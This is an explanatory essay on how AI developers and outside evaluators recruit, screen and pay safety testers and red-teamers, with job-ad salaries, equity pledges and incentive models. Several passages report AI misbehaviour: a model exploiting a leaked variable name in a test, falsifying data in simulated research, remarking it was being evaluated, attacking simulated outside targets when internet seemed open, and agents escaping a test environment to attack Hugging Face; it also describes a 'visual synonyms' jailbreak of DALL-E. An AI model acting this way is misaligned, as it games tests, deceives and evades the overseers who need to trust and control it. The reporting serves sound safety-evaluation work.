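# How AI developers recruit and retain safety evaluators and red-teamers, and whether mission or pay works better

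## What safety evaluators and red-teamers do, and why their work is hard to measure

Safety evaluators design and run tests of what an artificial intelligence model can do and how it behaves, to judge its risks. Red-teamers attack a model or product to find its faults before malicious users do. The two jobs overlap, and one person may do both. Much of the work happens at the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with government institutes, non-profits and specialist security firms to hire these people.

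AI developers offer safety evaluators and red-teamers both money and a mission. It is unclear which of the two brings better testers and better testing. The question is harder to answer for them than for salespeople, whose performance a company can measure by counting sales.

### The work

Evaluators first build a test, which takes a lot of expert labour when the ability is dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with that model in September, describes how the company built TroubleshootingBench, which measures whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory work. OpenAI suspects that practical lab skill is a main obstacle for a novice trying to make a biological weapon. It asked scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics and related fields to write out procedures they had used themselves, and to alter several steps of any they had adapted from a publication.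 For each procedure they wrote three questions, each containing a realistic error and the failed result it causes. Other experts reviewed the questions, which left 52 procedures and 156 questions. Twelve more scientists with doctorates then took the test. OpenAI set its warning threshold at the 80th-percentile expert score, 36.4%, and Astra scored 48.4%.

Running a test also calls for judgement. On another biology test, 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, Astra often declined to answer. Its raw score was 63%, well below the 80% threshold. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a success, to avoid understating what the model could do, which raised the score to 90%. On a third test, about protein binding, staff who read the transcripts noticed that some earlier versions of the model had worked out a fact that the test's designers meant to hide: a variable in the software had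 a name containing "single_true". OpenAI is retiring that test. If a less patient team had accepted the raw results, readers would have had no way to notice.

The US military coined the term "red-teaming" for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy, then the Soviet Union, hence "red" (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, 2024). Security engineers adopted the practice for staged break-ins to computer systems. With AI models, it now also includes provoking a model into hateful, false or dangerous answers.

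An employed red-teamer still does much the same work as a security engineer. Anthropic's job advertisement *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) lists duties that include simulating a real attack from start to finish, probing for payment fraud and coordinated manipulation of accounts, and writing software that repeats the attacks at scale. Machines now do part of the attacking, so part of the human job is to build and steer them. OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated red-teaming of Astra used 200,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, not counting the computing needed to run the attacking models.

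Red-teamers hand over a written record of their findings. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says that this record usually includes the prompt and the model's answer, the kind of harm, a rating of its severity, and the reasons for the rating. In one early case, red-teamers found that they could get OpenAI's image generator DALL-E to produce sexually explicit pictures by using "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden ones. OpenAI strengthened its defences before releasing the system. Staff also turn such findings into tests they can rerun on the next model.

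The last product is a report for the people who decide on a release. Testers advise them but cannot veto a release. In an advertisement that was online in August 2025 for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, Anthropic sought engineers who would contribute to "capability reports that directly inform model release decisions". (RSP stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules on which safeguards a model of a given ability needs.) For Astra, OpenAI staff wrote an internal report on the model's safeguards, a Safety Advisory Group received the report and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided.

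### Who does it, and on what terms

Employees have the most secure position and usually see the most. OpenAI's own red-teamers could read the company's internal safeguard policies and Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request, may have conflicting incentives, and may be unable to raise concerns in public without breaking a non-disclosure agreement. A developer's safety staff, the employees whose main job is to find or reduce the risks of its models, includes more than testers. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to prevent catastrophic misuse, including jobs for analysts who enforce the company's rules on nuclear and radiological harms.

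Contractors and crowdworkers work for the length of a campaign or a batch of tasks. Early on, Anthropic enlisted several hundred untrained crowdworkers and told them to make its chatbot behave badly. OpenAI instead sought help from more than 50 experts for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Gillespie and colleagues, companies may reward such experts with prestige, free use of the model or a chance of a job rather than money.

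Outside evaluators are organisations, separate from the developer, that test its models. Those that tested Astra before release included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body; Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by models; SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks; and Irregular, a security firm. Outside evaluators may publish under their own name. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, for instance, reports that the model succeeded on 39% of the firm's "Hard" hacking challenges, against 17% for the previous model, and on none of the "Elite" ones. Ahmad and colleagues at OpenAI favour using outsiders partly because their independence reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest. That independence is limited because the developer still controls how much access they get, which was three days for Apollo's tests of Astra.

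Bounty hunters have no contract. A bounty pays anyone who reports a fault that meets published rules, so a hunter who searches for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. Anthropic ran a live bounty alongside external red-teaming when it tested a model in 2026, and it also counts a bounty programme among its standing protections against misuse.

Some of this work is unpaid. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Milton and colleagues, 2024) counts volunteers and ordinary users among red-teamers, and more than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. People can also move between these categories. Anthropic wants applicants for its red-teaming job to have a public body of work, such as disclosed bounty reports, so bounty hunters can use their past reports to support an application.

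### The trouble with finding nothing

When a team tests a model and reports no serious fault, the report looks the same whether the model is sound or the team searched badly.

An employer learns little about a team's care from a report of no faults, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a certain fault. If the fault exists, a careful team finds it 80% of the time and a careless team 20% of the time. The careful team will report nothing if there is no fault (probability 0.5) or if it misses one (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1), for a total of 0.6. For the careless team, the total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. An employer who began with a 50% suspicion that the team was careless should raise it to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, after a null report. To become 90% sure, the employer would need six null reports in a row, each on a fresh model with the same odds of a fault. The employer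 learns even less when the models are safer. If the probability of a fault is 10%, one null report raises the suspicion only from 50% to about 52%.

But the quality of the team matters a great deal to anyone who relies on the report. If the careful team reports finding no fault, there is still a one in six chance that the fault exists, compared with four in nine if the report comes from the careless team.

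A finding is more informative. In the example, one discovered fault cuts the probability that the tester was careless from 50% to 20%. But judging testers by how many faults they find gives them a reason to look for easy ones and neglect the slow search for a grave one. Economists have a formal model of this problem. An employer could also plant faults and see who catches them. This would measure skill directly, but only skill at finding the kinds of faults someone had already thought of.

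Real test results are hard to interpret too. Four private red-teaming organisations searched Astra for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's refusals, and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. Apollo found that the model falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. It was not much reassured by low rates like this, because it had so little time for testing and because about half the samples at the highest reasoning setting included a remark that the model was being evaluated. OpenAI itself says that its capability tests give a lower bound, and that a rate of zero in one test does not establish that the model will behave well elsewhere.

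Two teams also ran similar tests on Astra, and only one found a problem. OpenAI gave the model very hard hacking problems and planted a tempting shortcut through a system it had no permission to attack. Astra never took the shortcut. The UK AI Security Institute gave it a difficult exercise in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets, all of them simulated, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. These results are hard to interpret because Astra often considered that the setting might be a simulation and may have acted on that thought. Still, a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have had a more favorable view of the model, even though neither team had been careless.

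Success is also hard to value. During the same campaign, OpenAI's staff found new jailbreaks that elicited help with writing attack software, and put countermeasures in place. A criminal might have found those jailbreaks within a week of release, or nobody might ever have found them. Harm that doesn't happen leaves no record, so nobody can credit the tester who prevented it.

Employers may also not want to know about serious problems. A serious finding may delay a release or require the company to pay for new safeguards, and the people affected may also set the tester's pay and prospects. Everyday feedback is also skewed towards complaints that safeguards are too strict. In *Data Scientist, Preparedness*, an advertisement for a job on the team that tracks catastrophic risks, OpenAI seeks someone to reduce both over-blocking, where safeguards get in the way of legitimate users, and under-blocking,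 where they miss a harm. Customers complain about over-blocking, but someone who has just obtained help with a weapon does not report it. A manager who relied on complaints would keep concluding that the safety staff were too strict.

### Applying, working and staying

Asking whether mission or pay "works better" combines three questions: who applies, how well they work once hired, and whether they stay. The selection effect of a job offer is its effect on the kind of people who apply, accept and stay. The effort effect is the effect of pay or mission on what the same person does once hired. Retention, or how long people stay, depends partly on selection, but it needs its own evidence because what attracts a person to a job may not be what keeps them there.

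Pay and mission could easily have different effects on recruitment, effort and retention. A higher salary might attract stronger engineers along with people who don't care about safety, give neither group a reason to spend extra time reading transcripts, and make both slower to leave. A strong mission might attract people who read transcripts unasked but quit as soon as they decide the company has abandoned it. If a company with a strong mission had better testers, the reason could be that careful people apply there or that the mission makes people careful. Only in the second case would talking more about the mission improve existing staff. No known experiment has compared mission and pay among salaried safety staff at an AI developer, so the evidence has to come from other occupations or less controlled observation.

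Intrinsic motivation and mission motivation are easy to confuse. Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do a task because the task itself is interesting or satisfying. A red-teamer who loves breaking things has it, and might enjoy attacking the model of a company they despise. Mission motivation is the wish to do a job because one values what the organisation is trying to achieve. It can keep a person doing work that nobody would enjoy, such as checking the same test for the fourth time.

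Performance pay, such as a bonus, piece rate or bounty, rises with a measured result, so unlike a fixed salary it needs something to measure. Equity means shares, or rights to shares, which employees usually come to own gradually as they stay in the job. This schedule is called vesting, and it affects retention most directly. Crowding out happens when offering money for a task reduces a person's own motivation to do it. For example, a volunteer who happily gives up weekends to attack chatbots might start to see the hobby as a badly paid job after being offered $20 per fault.

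Employers don't have to choose between mission and pay. In *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, OpenAI looks for people who are "motivated by agent safety", doesn't require earlier safety work, and offers a high salary plus equity. Anthropic tells applicants that it highly values their answer to why they want to work there. It also pays well and offers to match equity that employees donate, which turns part of their pay into a contribution to a cause. For employers like these, the practical question is what more money, or a more credible mission, would add to an offer that already includes both.

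## What job advertisements, company policies and filings show about hiring and pay

Anthropic and OpenAI advertise salaries for safety testers that are about as high as those for senior engineers, so people who take these jobs for the mission do not have to accept low pay. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests several developers' models, offers salaries nearly as high. But it cannot offer shares, which at Anthropic can be worth far more than the salary.

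### Advertised salaries

Two of the best-paid testing jobs are in Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a small research group that studies what advanced models can do and builds defences against their misuse. Anthropic advertises them as *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* and *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)*. For comparison, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) gives the base salary of the company's "staff" software engineers, a senior grade. *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports the pay for the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, and IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* covers a research job on the same team. METR's figures come from a repost of its advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff,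 Evaluation Execution*.

| Employer | Job | Advertised annual salary | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Researcher or engineer, Frontier Red Team | $320,000–$850,000 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Red-team engineer, Safeguards | $320,000–$405,000 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Staff software engineer (not a safety job) | $320,000–$405,000 | Fore |
| OpenAI | Head of Preparedness | $555,000, plus equity | Rogelberg |
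| OpenAI | Safety researcher, Preparedness | $295,000–$445,000 | IBTimes UK |
| METR | Evaluation staff | $286,000–$503,000 | METR |

Anthropic's red-team engineer and staff software engineer jobs have the same salary range, so an engineer who moved from building its products to attacking them would probably see little change in salary. The pattern looks similar at OpenAI, where IBTimes UK describes the Preparedness range as what a senior machine-learning engineer earns at a leading developer. Equal pay makes it easier to recruit good engineers into safety work, but it also removes one way to test their motives. If safety jobs paid $100,000 less, taking one would show that a person valued something about the work other than money.

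Anthropic's pay range for the Frontier Red Team covers jobs at several levels, which it fills through one advertisement, and it asks for more experience at the higher levels. In the security version of the job, it expects senior hires to set the research strategy and manage relationships with other teams as well as run experiments. A new hire who mostly runs tests may earn much closer to the bottom of the range, $320,000, than to the top, $850,000.

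METR promises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and the figures mostly support this. Its lowest salary is about 11% below Anthropic's, and its highest is 13% above the top of OpenAI's range for a Preparedness researcher. It also matches employees' retirement savings up to 8% of salary and offers 21 weeks of parental leave. As a non-profit, however, it has no shares to give its staff.

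The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has to work within the civil service's pay arrangements. It splits a technical employee's pay into a base salary and a "technical talent allowance", which according to AISI's *Careers* is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. The institute makes a pension contribution of 28.97% on the base salary only. For example, a hypothetical employee with a base salary of £60,000 and an allowance of £40,000 would receive a pension contribution of £17,382, compared with £28,970 if the whole £100,000 were base salary.

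Outside evaluators also offer access, influence and research freedom, which are separate from salary and not strictly part of the mission. AISI promises access to models before their release, contact with the Prime Minister's AI adviser and freedom to do research "without product pressure". METR tells applicants that people generally treat it as the standard independent assessor, and that governments use its measurements to inform policy. Someone might join either organisation to see unreleased models or gain influence, without caring especially about safety. It is therefore hard to attribute a well-qualified person's choice of METR over a better-paid job to the mission alone.

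Location and immigration rules limit who can take these jobs, whether mission or pay attracts them. Anthropic hires for the Frontier Red Team only in San Francisco, and METR expects technical staff in its Berkeley office three to five days a week, so the two compete for people willing to live in the same area. METR can probably sponsor a type of work visa that is exempt from the annual US limit, which gives it an advantage with some foreign applicants. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but some jobs need a security clearance that usually requires two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten years.

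The advertisements contain no sign of performance pay for testers. In all three of its red-team advertisements, Anthropic mentions bonuses only for sales jobs, where the published range includes the commission or bonus for meeting the target. This is consistent with the difficulty of measuring testers' work. Anthropic may still pay safety staff unadvertised bonuses. It can also reward them through promotion, which could be worth a great deal when one job's range runs from $320,000 to $850,000. A manager's opinion of a tester can therefore affect their pay even without a formula linking the two.

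### Screening for mission

High pay gives developers reason to worry about who applies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, according to a source in Axios' *Scoop*. Anthropic tries to address this concern about the selection effect at several points in the hiring process.

Anthropic's application form for the Frontier Red Team has a question about why applicants want to work at the company, and Anthropic tells them that great answers are often 200 to 400 words long. In both advertisements for that team, Anthropic looks for people who "care deeply about AI safety". The list of requirements for the Safeguards job contains nothing similar. Anthropic asks for experience in breaking into computer systems and jailbreaking models, and treats an understanding of AI safety beyond ordinary security as a preference. The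 company seems to want commitment to the mission most in research jobs, where staff choose many of their own questions, and to put skill first in a job closer to standard security work.

Every candidate then has a culture interview with an employee nominated to conduct it. According to Axios, the interviewer asks about a moral quandary the candidate has faced and how they handled it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said that interviewers receive suggested questions rather than a full script, which could explain the difference.

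Accounts differ on how long Anthropic has asked candidates the stock question. Two former employees told Axios that it had not previously been part of the process, while posts on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, indicate that candidates were asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". These accounts could all be true if Anthropic added the question to an existing interview after the two former employees left. It may have done so as its shares became valuable, but the accounts do not establish when or why.

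It is also unclear what counts as a good answer. One anonymous writer on Blind told the interviewer that they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. The interviewer did not seem to like this. We can't tell from a single anonymous post how Anthropic scores the interview. But if interviewers do mark down such answers, they may be turning away candid people, and safety testers need candour to report unwelcome results.

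Anthropic makes successful candidates a fixed offer and does not negotiate. This prevents a good bargainer from earning more than an equally good tester who dislikes haggling. It may also deter people who care mainly about money, since they cannot use a competing offer to raise their pay, but only if another company offers them more than Anthropic does.

Paid coaching weakens the interview as a test of motive. Fore reports that some candidates spend more than $4,000 on preparation. Aline Lerner, who founded the coaching company Interviewing.io, justifies the cost by pointing to salary increases of $200,000. On those figures, coaching pays for itself within a year if it raises the chance of getting the job by two percentage points. Much of the coaching is mock interviews with engineers, so it may mainly improve technical answers. But candidates can now learn about the stock question without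 a coach, because the press has published it.

Preparation could make the interview much less useful for identifying candidates who are committed to the mission, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all candidates are committed, and 90% of those give an answer the interviewer likes. If only 30% of the other candidates do so, 75% of those who pass are committed. If preparation raises that 30% to 80%, only 53% of those who pass are committed, barely more than the 50% among all candidates. Preparation may have less effect on the question about a past moral quandary, since an interviewer can press for details and sometimes check them.

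OpenAI considers it "especially important" that its Preparedness researcher be "tasteful and strategic". The job involves protecting models against data poisoning (tampering with their training data), building tools to interpret their reasoning, and tracking how far AI is automating the company's own research. IBTimes UK suggests that the requirement is partly about tact, because overstating a hypothetical danger could alarm investors and understating it would defeat the purpose of the job. Tact could help a tester persuade executives to act on a finding, but screening for it could also lead the company to prefer people who do not press unwelcome findings very hard.

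Candidates can also judge an employer's commitment to its mission by what the employer has given up for it. Axios notes that Anthropic lost government contracts because it refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and that it limited access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Neither example clearly proves that the company will sacrifice money. Anthropic's app rose to first place on the US download charts after the dispute with the military, and the company may have gained more customers than it lost.

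### Work tests and fellowships

Employers interview candidates and also ask them to do some of the work. METR's hiring process can include a coding test, one or more take-home tasks, technical and behavioural interviews, and a trial in its office that typically lasts about two days. METR covers travel and lodging, and it pays candidates for the tests and the trial if visa and other restrictions allow. Applicants for technical jobs at AISI write a short statement, complete one or two skills assessments and have two to four interviews, including a conversation with the institute's leaders.

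A work test also lets the employer plant faults and count how many the candidate catches. METR wants people who read closely and can spot bugs in transcripts. It also wants "speed and scrappiness", meaning they quickly find the small part of a task that brings most of the benefit. These qualities can conflict, and a trial lets METR see how a candidate balances them when time is limited.

Candidates know that someone is watching, and almost anyone who wants a $400,000 job can read transcripts carefully for two days. The employer wants to know whether they will still do it in their second year, after a long run of models with no serious faults.

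Anthropic runs a safety fellowship that pays $3,850 a week, according to IBTimes UK. Over a full year, that would be about $200,000, or 63% of the lowest salary for its red-team engineers. The company can watch a fellow do research for weeks before deciding whether to offer a permanent job, and it does not have to dismiss anyone who does poorly. The fellow can also find out whether colleagues take safety as seriously as the recruiters did.

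How much accepting a fellowship shows about a person's motives depends on what they earned before. An engineer who leaves a secure $320,000 job gives up about $2,300 a week before tax, a sacrifice that is harder to fake than an interview answer. For a recent graduate, the fellowship may be the best-paid work available, so accepting it shows little about motive. Fellowships are probably more useful for identifying skill and bringing in new people than for distinguishing people motivated by mission from those motivated by money.

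### Equity and charitable pledges

Anthropic's safety staff receive equity as well as salary. On 26 October, the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company submits to the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public. By then many employees had pledged some of their shares to charity, and the value of those pledges gives a rough idea of how much equity the staff hold.

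TechCrunch estimates that Anthropic employees may have pledged about $23 billion to charity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The pledges average roughly $4.3 million per employee, not counting any shares that people kept for themselves. Individual amounts vary widely, since early employees probably hold far more than recent ones, and some of the pledges may come from people who have left. Even so, a METR employee at the top of the advertised pay range would need more than eight years to earn $4.3 million.

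Anthropic matches these donations with shares of its own, giving three for each share pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each share pledged by newer employees. TechCrunch estimates the company's contribution at $53 billion, or about $2.30 for each dollar that employees give. At that average, longer-serving staff would have made about 65% of the pledges by value.

The donation match is a more reliable test of motive than an interview question. Shares worth $1 million to an employee who plans to spend the money can be worth two or four times as much to one who plans to donate it, so the offer is most attractive to the people Anthropic says it wants. Nobody gains from pretending to be generous, because the company adds nothing until an employee gives shares away. But newer employees, whose motives worry Amodei, get a smaller match.

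An employee who pledges shares to charity still has a financial interest in the company. With a three-for-one match, each dollar the pledged shares gain brings the charity four more dollars. A tester who hopes to fund malaria nets or safety research has an unselfish reason to want a high share price, and perhaps to hesitate before reporting a fault that could delay a release. Colleagues have already pledged so much that one employee's shares hardly change how much the causes receive, but a tester who cares about those causes still wants the whole pool to grow, and so would have a conflict of interest even without owning any shares.

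Anthropic employees who pledge shares to charity also get votes. The company created five classes of shares. Employees other than the co-founders can hold Class E shares, which carry a vote on limited matters but no claim on profits, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. As thezvi reads the filing, the number of votes depends almost entirely on how many shares an employee has pledged. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust.

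Safety staff who have given up some of their personal gain get a say in how the company is run, which could make the mission more credible to them. But their votes could also help the founders overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to protect that mission. A recent recruit with few shares to pledge gets few votes, however much they care about safety.

Anthropic gives investors a milder version of the warning in the stock question. NDTV Profit reports that the company tells them in a filing that it may delay or abandon opportunities to pursue its public purpose, even when this lowers the value of their shares in the near term. thezvi thinks the filing plays down how much the company is willing to sacrifice for safety. A company has a reason to play this down when it sells shares, just as it has a reason to stress sacrifice when it interviews applicants.

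Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so employees may be rich on paper for years before they can spend anything. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to 20% of the shares held by current and former employees with at least two years' service, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The two-year rule gave recent hires a reason to stay if they expected another buyback on the same terms, but people who had already served two years did not have to stay to benefit. Cash from a sale may even make leaving easier, because someone with $2 million can afford a lower salary elsewhere.

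### METR's hiring shortage

Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Business Insider that the organisation was short of talent rather than funds, according to Business Standard. METR had about 35 employees at the time. It has since secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. Paying all 35 people the top advertised salary of $503,000 would cost about $17.6 million a year, so the new money could cover their salaries for four years, excluding computing and other costs.

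These salaries, combined with METR's mission, have not attracted enough people who meet its standards, but that does not show that money fails to attract safety evaluators. One possible reason for the shortage is that very few people have the skills. METR wants strong software engineers who also read closely, work fast and, ideally, write well and have good judgement about research. If only a few hundred people fit that description, higher pay would mostly move them from one employer to another.

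Another possible reason is that METR's pay is not very competitive once equity is included. Someone who chose METR over Anthropic in 2024 would have given up shares that later became extremely valuable. Anthropic also recruits on a far larger scale. In August 2026 it had 47 openings in security alone, by Fore's count, which is more than METR's whole staff. METR could offer $800,000, and might be able to afford that for a few people. It is unclear from Barnes's remarks whether METR has held back because more money would not help, because it fears attracting the wrong people, or because it wants to keep pay fair among existing staff.

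The shortage has already affected the quality of testing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher from another non-profit, investigated. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site over three visits, and so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More investigators would have helped, but so would more time on site, which OpenAI controlled.

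### Bringing outside evaluators inside

Developers can use outside testers instead of hiring more of their own. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and Apollo Research, as well as with Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, and Goodfire, a company that studies their inner workings. The evaluators can see some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

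Such agreements affect how much access an evaluator gives up by working outside a developer. Employees have usually seen the most, so a tester who wanted to understand a model thoroughly had a reason to join the company that built it, even if an independent job appealed more. The November agreements give outsiders more access, but still less than employees have. Equal access would let METR make recruits a better offer.

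Apollo has the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, examining whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company's safeguards would detect this. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may report any refusal to confirm.

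METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the work is narrower than METR proposed. Transluce has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and it cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks and with broader access. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work.

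OpenAI also has some control over who does the testing. According to Mother Jones, in many cases it approves each member of the outside team and chooses which employees they may interview. A company has good reasons to check anyone who will see its source code and unreleased models. But the power to reject people also gives evaluation organizations a reason to send staff OpenAI will accept, and it may discourage testers who hope to return from being too troublesome. An organization that hires testers for their independence could therefore have difficulty placing the most independent of them.

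Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, described outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised them much more. thezvi similarly objects that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He still considers the agreements worthwhile because OpenAI chose credible partners and will let them investigate serious questions. A job inside OpenAI still offers job seekers a fuller view of the company than a temporary place on one of these teams.

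Anthropic, by contrast, chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter, saying that firms doing this work should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. An Accenture employee who finds a serious fault could put both the testing contract and the larger partnership at risk. However, a large firm can assign existing staff to the project, while METR would have to take people off other evaluations or hire new ones. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would pay for the work themselves. They would not depend on payment from Anthropic,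 but they would face the same shortage of researchers as METR.

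## What economic theory predicts about pay and motivation

Anthropic and OpenAI offer testers high salaries and advertise no bonuses for them. Economic theory gives a good reason for this, because a bonus for work an employer can measure may draw effort away from work it can't. The theory is less clear about how high the salary should be.

### Counted and uncounted work

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modeled jobs that contain several tasks. In one of their examples, a school can measure basic skills with a standard test but can't easily measure curiosity or creative thinking. If pay rises with test scores, teachers have a reason to neglect everything else. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

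A simplified version of the model shows what this means for an evaluator, whose reported faults are easier to count than careful searching. Let x be the effort an evaluator puts into findings that the employer counts, and y the effort put into search that it does not count. The evaluator earns a bonus b for each unit of x, and gets satisfaction m from each unit of either kind of work, because both serve the mission. The evaluator then chooses x and y to maximise:

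bx + m(x + y) − ½(x² + y²) − ½xy

The squared terms mean that work becomes more tiring as it goes on. The last term means that effort on one kind of work makes further effort on the other more tiring. At the best choice, a little more of either kind of work brings no net gain, so b + m = x + ½y and m = y + ½x. Solving these gives x = (4b + 2m)/3 and y = 2(m − b)/3 if the bonus is no larger than m. With a larger bonus, the evaluator does no uncounted search.

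| Mission motivation (m) | Bonus (b) | Counted findings (x) | Uncounted search (y) | Total value if y is worth three times x | Total value if they are worth the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For an evaluator with some mission motivation, each unit of bonus adds 4/3 to x and takes 2/3 from y, so the bonus is worthwhile only when a unit of y is worth less than twice a unit of x. This comparison leaves out the cost of the bonus, which the employer could recover by offering a lower salary. A unit of y may well be worth more than that in tests for catastrophic risks, because one overlooked route to a weapon could matter more than dozens of minor jailbreaks, but it may be worth less in routine product testing.

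When y is worth three times x, the employer would do even better by fining the evaluator 0.5 for each unit of x. The evaluator would then put all effort into uncounted search, producing a total value of 3. In practice, however, an evaluator fined for findings would stop reporting them. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the general point that if workers can freely lower their measured results, the best bonus may be zero even when the measure is perfectly reliable.

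Salary is not in the formula because the evaluator receives it whatever x and y are. It can persuade someone to take the job, but in this example only m produces any uncounted search. When y is worth three times x, raising m from 1 to 1.5 does more for the employer than any bonus. But an employer can't set m as it sets a salary; it has to find people who care more or make its mission more credible, which may reduce its revenue. If m is zero, nobody works without a bonus, so an employer whose evaluators have no interest in the mission does better by paying a bonus for the findings it can count.

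The result assumes that the two kinds of work compete. Hunting for easy faults might instead teach an evaluator where the hard ones are. In that case, the last term in the formula would have a plus sign, and raising the bonus from 0 to 0.5 with m at 1 would increase y from 2 to 2.33. Theory alone cannot establish which case describes red-teaming.

Employers can also split work by how easily it can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend strong incentives for the worker who does the easily measured tasks and weak incentives for the worker who does the rest, even if the two workers are identical. A developer could, for example, pay bounties for jailbreaks and leave open-ended search to salaried staff. This doesn't remove every tradeoff between speed and care, because some occur within a single task, such as reading a transcript.

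The model also helps explain why contractors tend to face stronger incentives than employees. A magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. In fast food, franchise owners pay at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically have no explicit incentive pay. Employers who pay a flat wage have more reason to restrict outside work, because their staff lose no commission when they spend time on something else. A developer might therefore forbid its salaried red-teamers from pursuing other companies' bounties during working hours.

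### Matching people to missions

So far m has been a fixed quality of the evaluator. Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), let it depend on the employer too. In their model, a worker can raise a project's chance of success by working harder, and gets more satisfaction from success if they share the employer's mission than if they prefer a different one. The worker's effort, measured as the chance of success, equals the bonus for success plus this satisfaction. If the worker has no good offer elsewhere, the employer's best bonus is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker, or zero if it is worth more to the worker.

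For example, suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A poorly matched worker who values it at 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.25 and succeeds 35% of the time. A well-matched worker who values it at 0.3 succeeds more often, 45% of the time, for a smaller bonus of 0.15.

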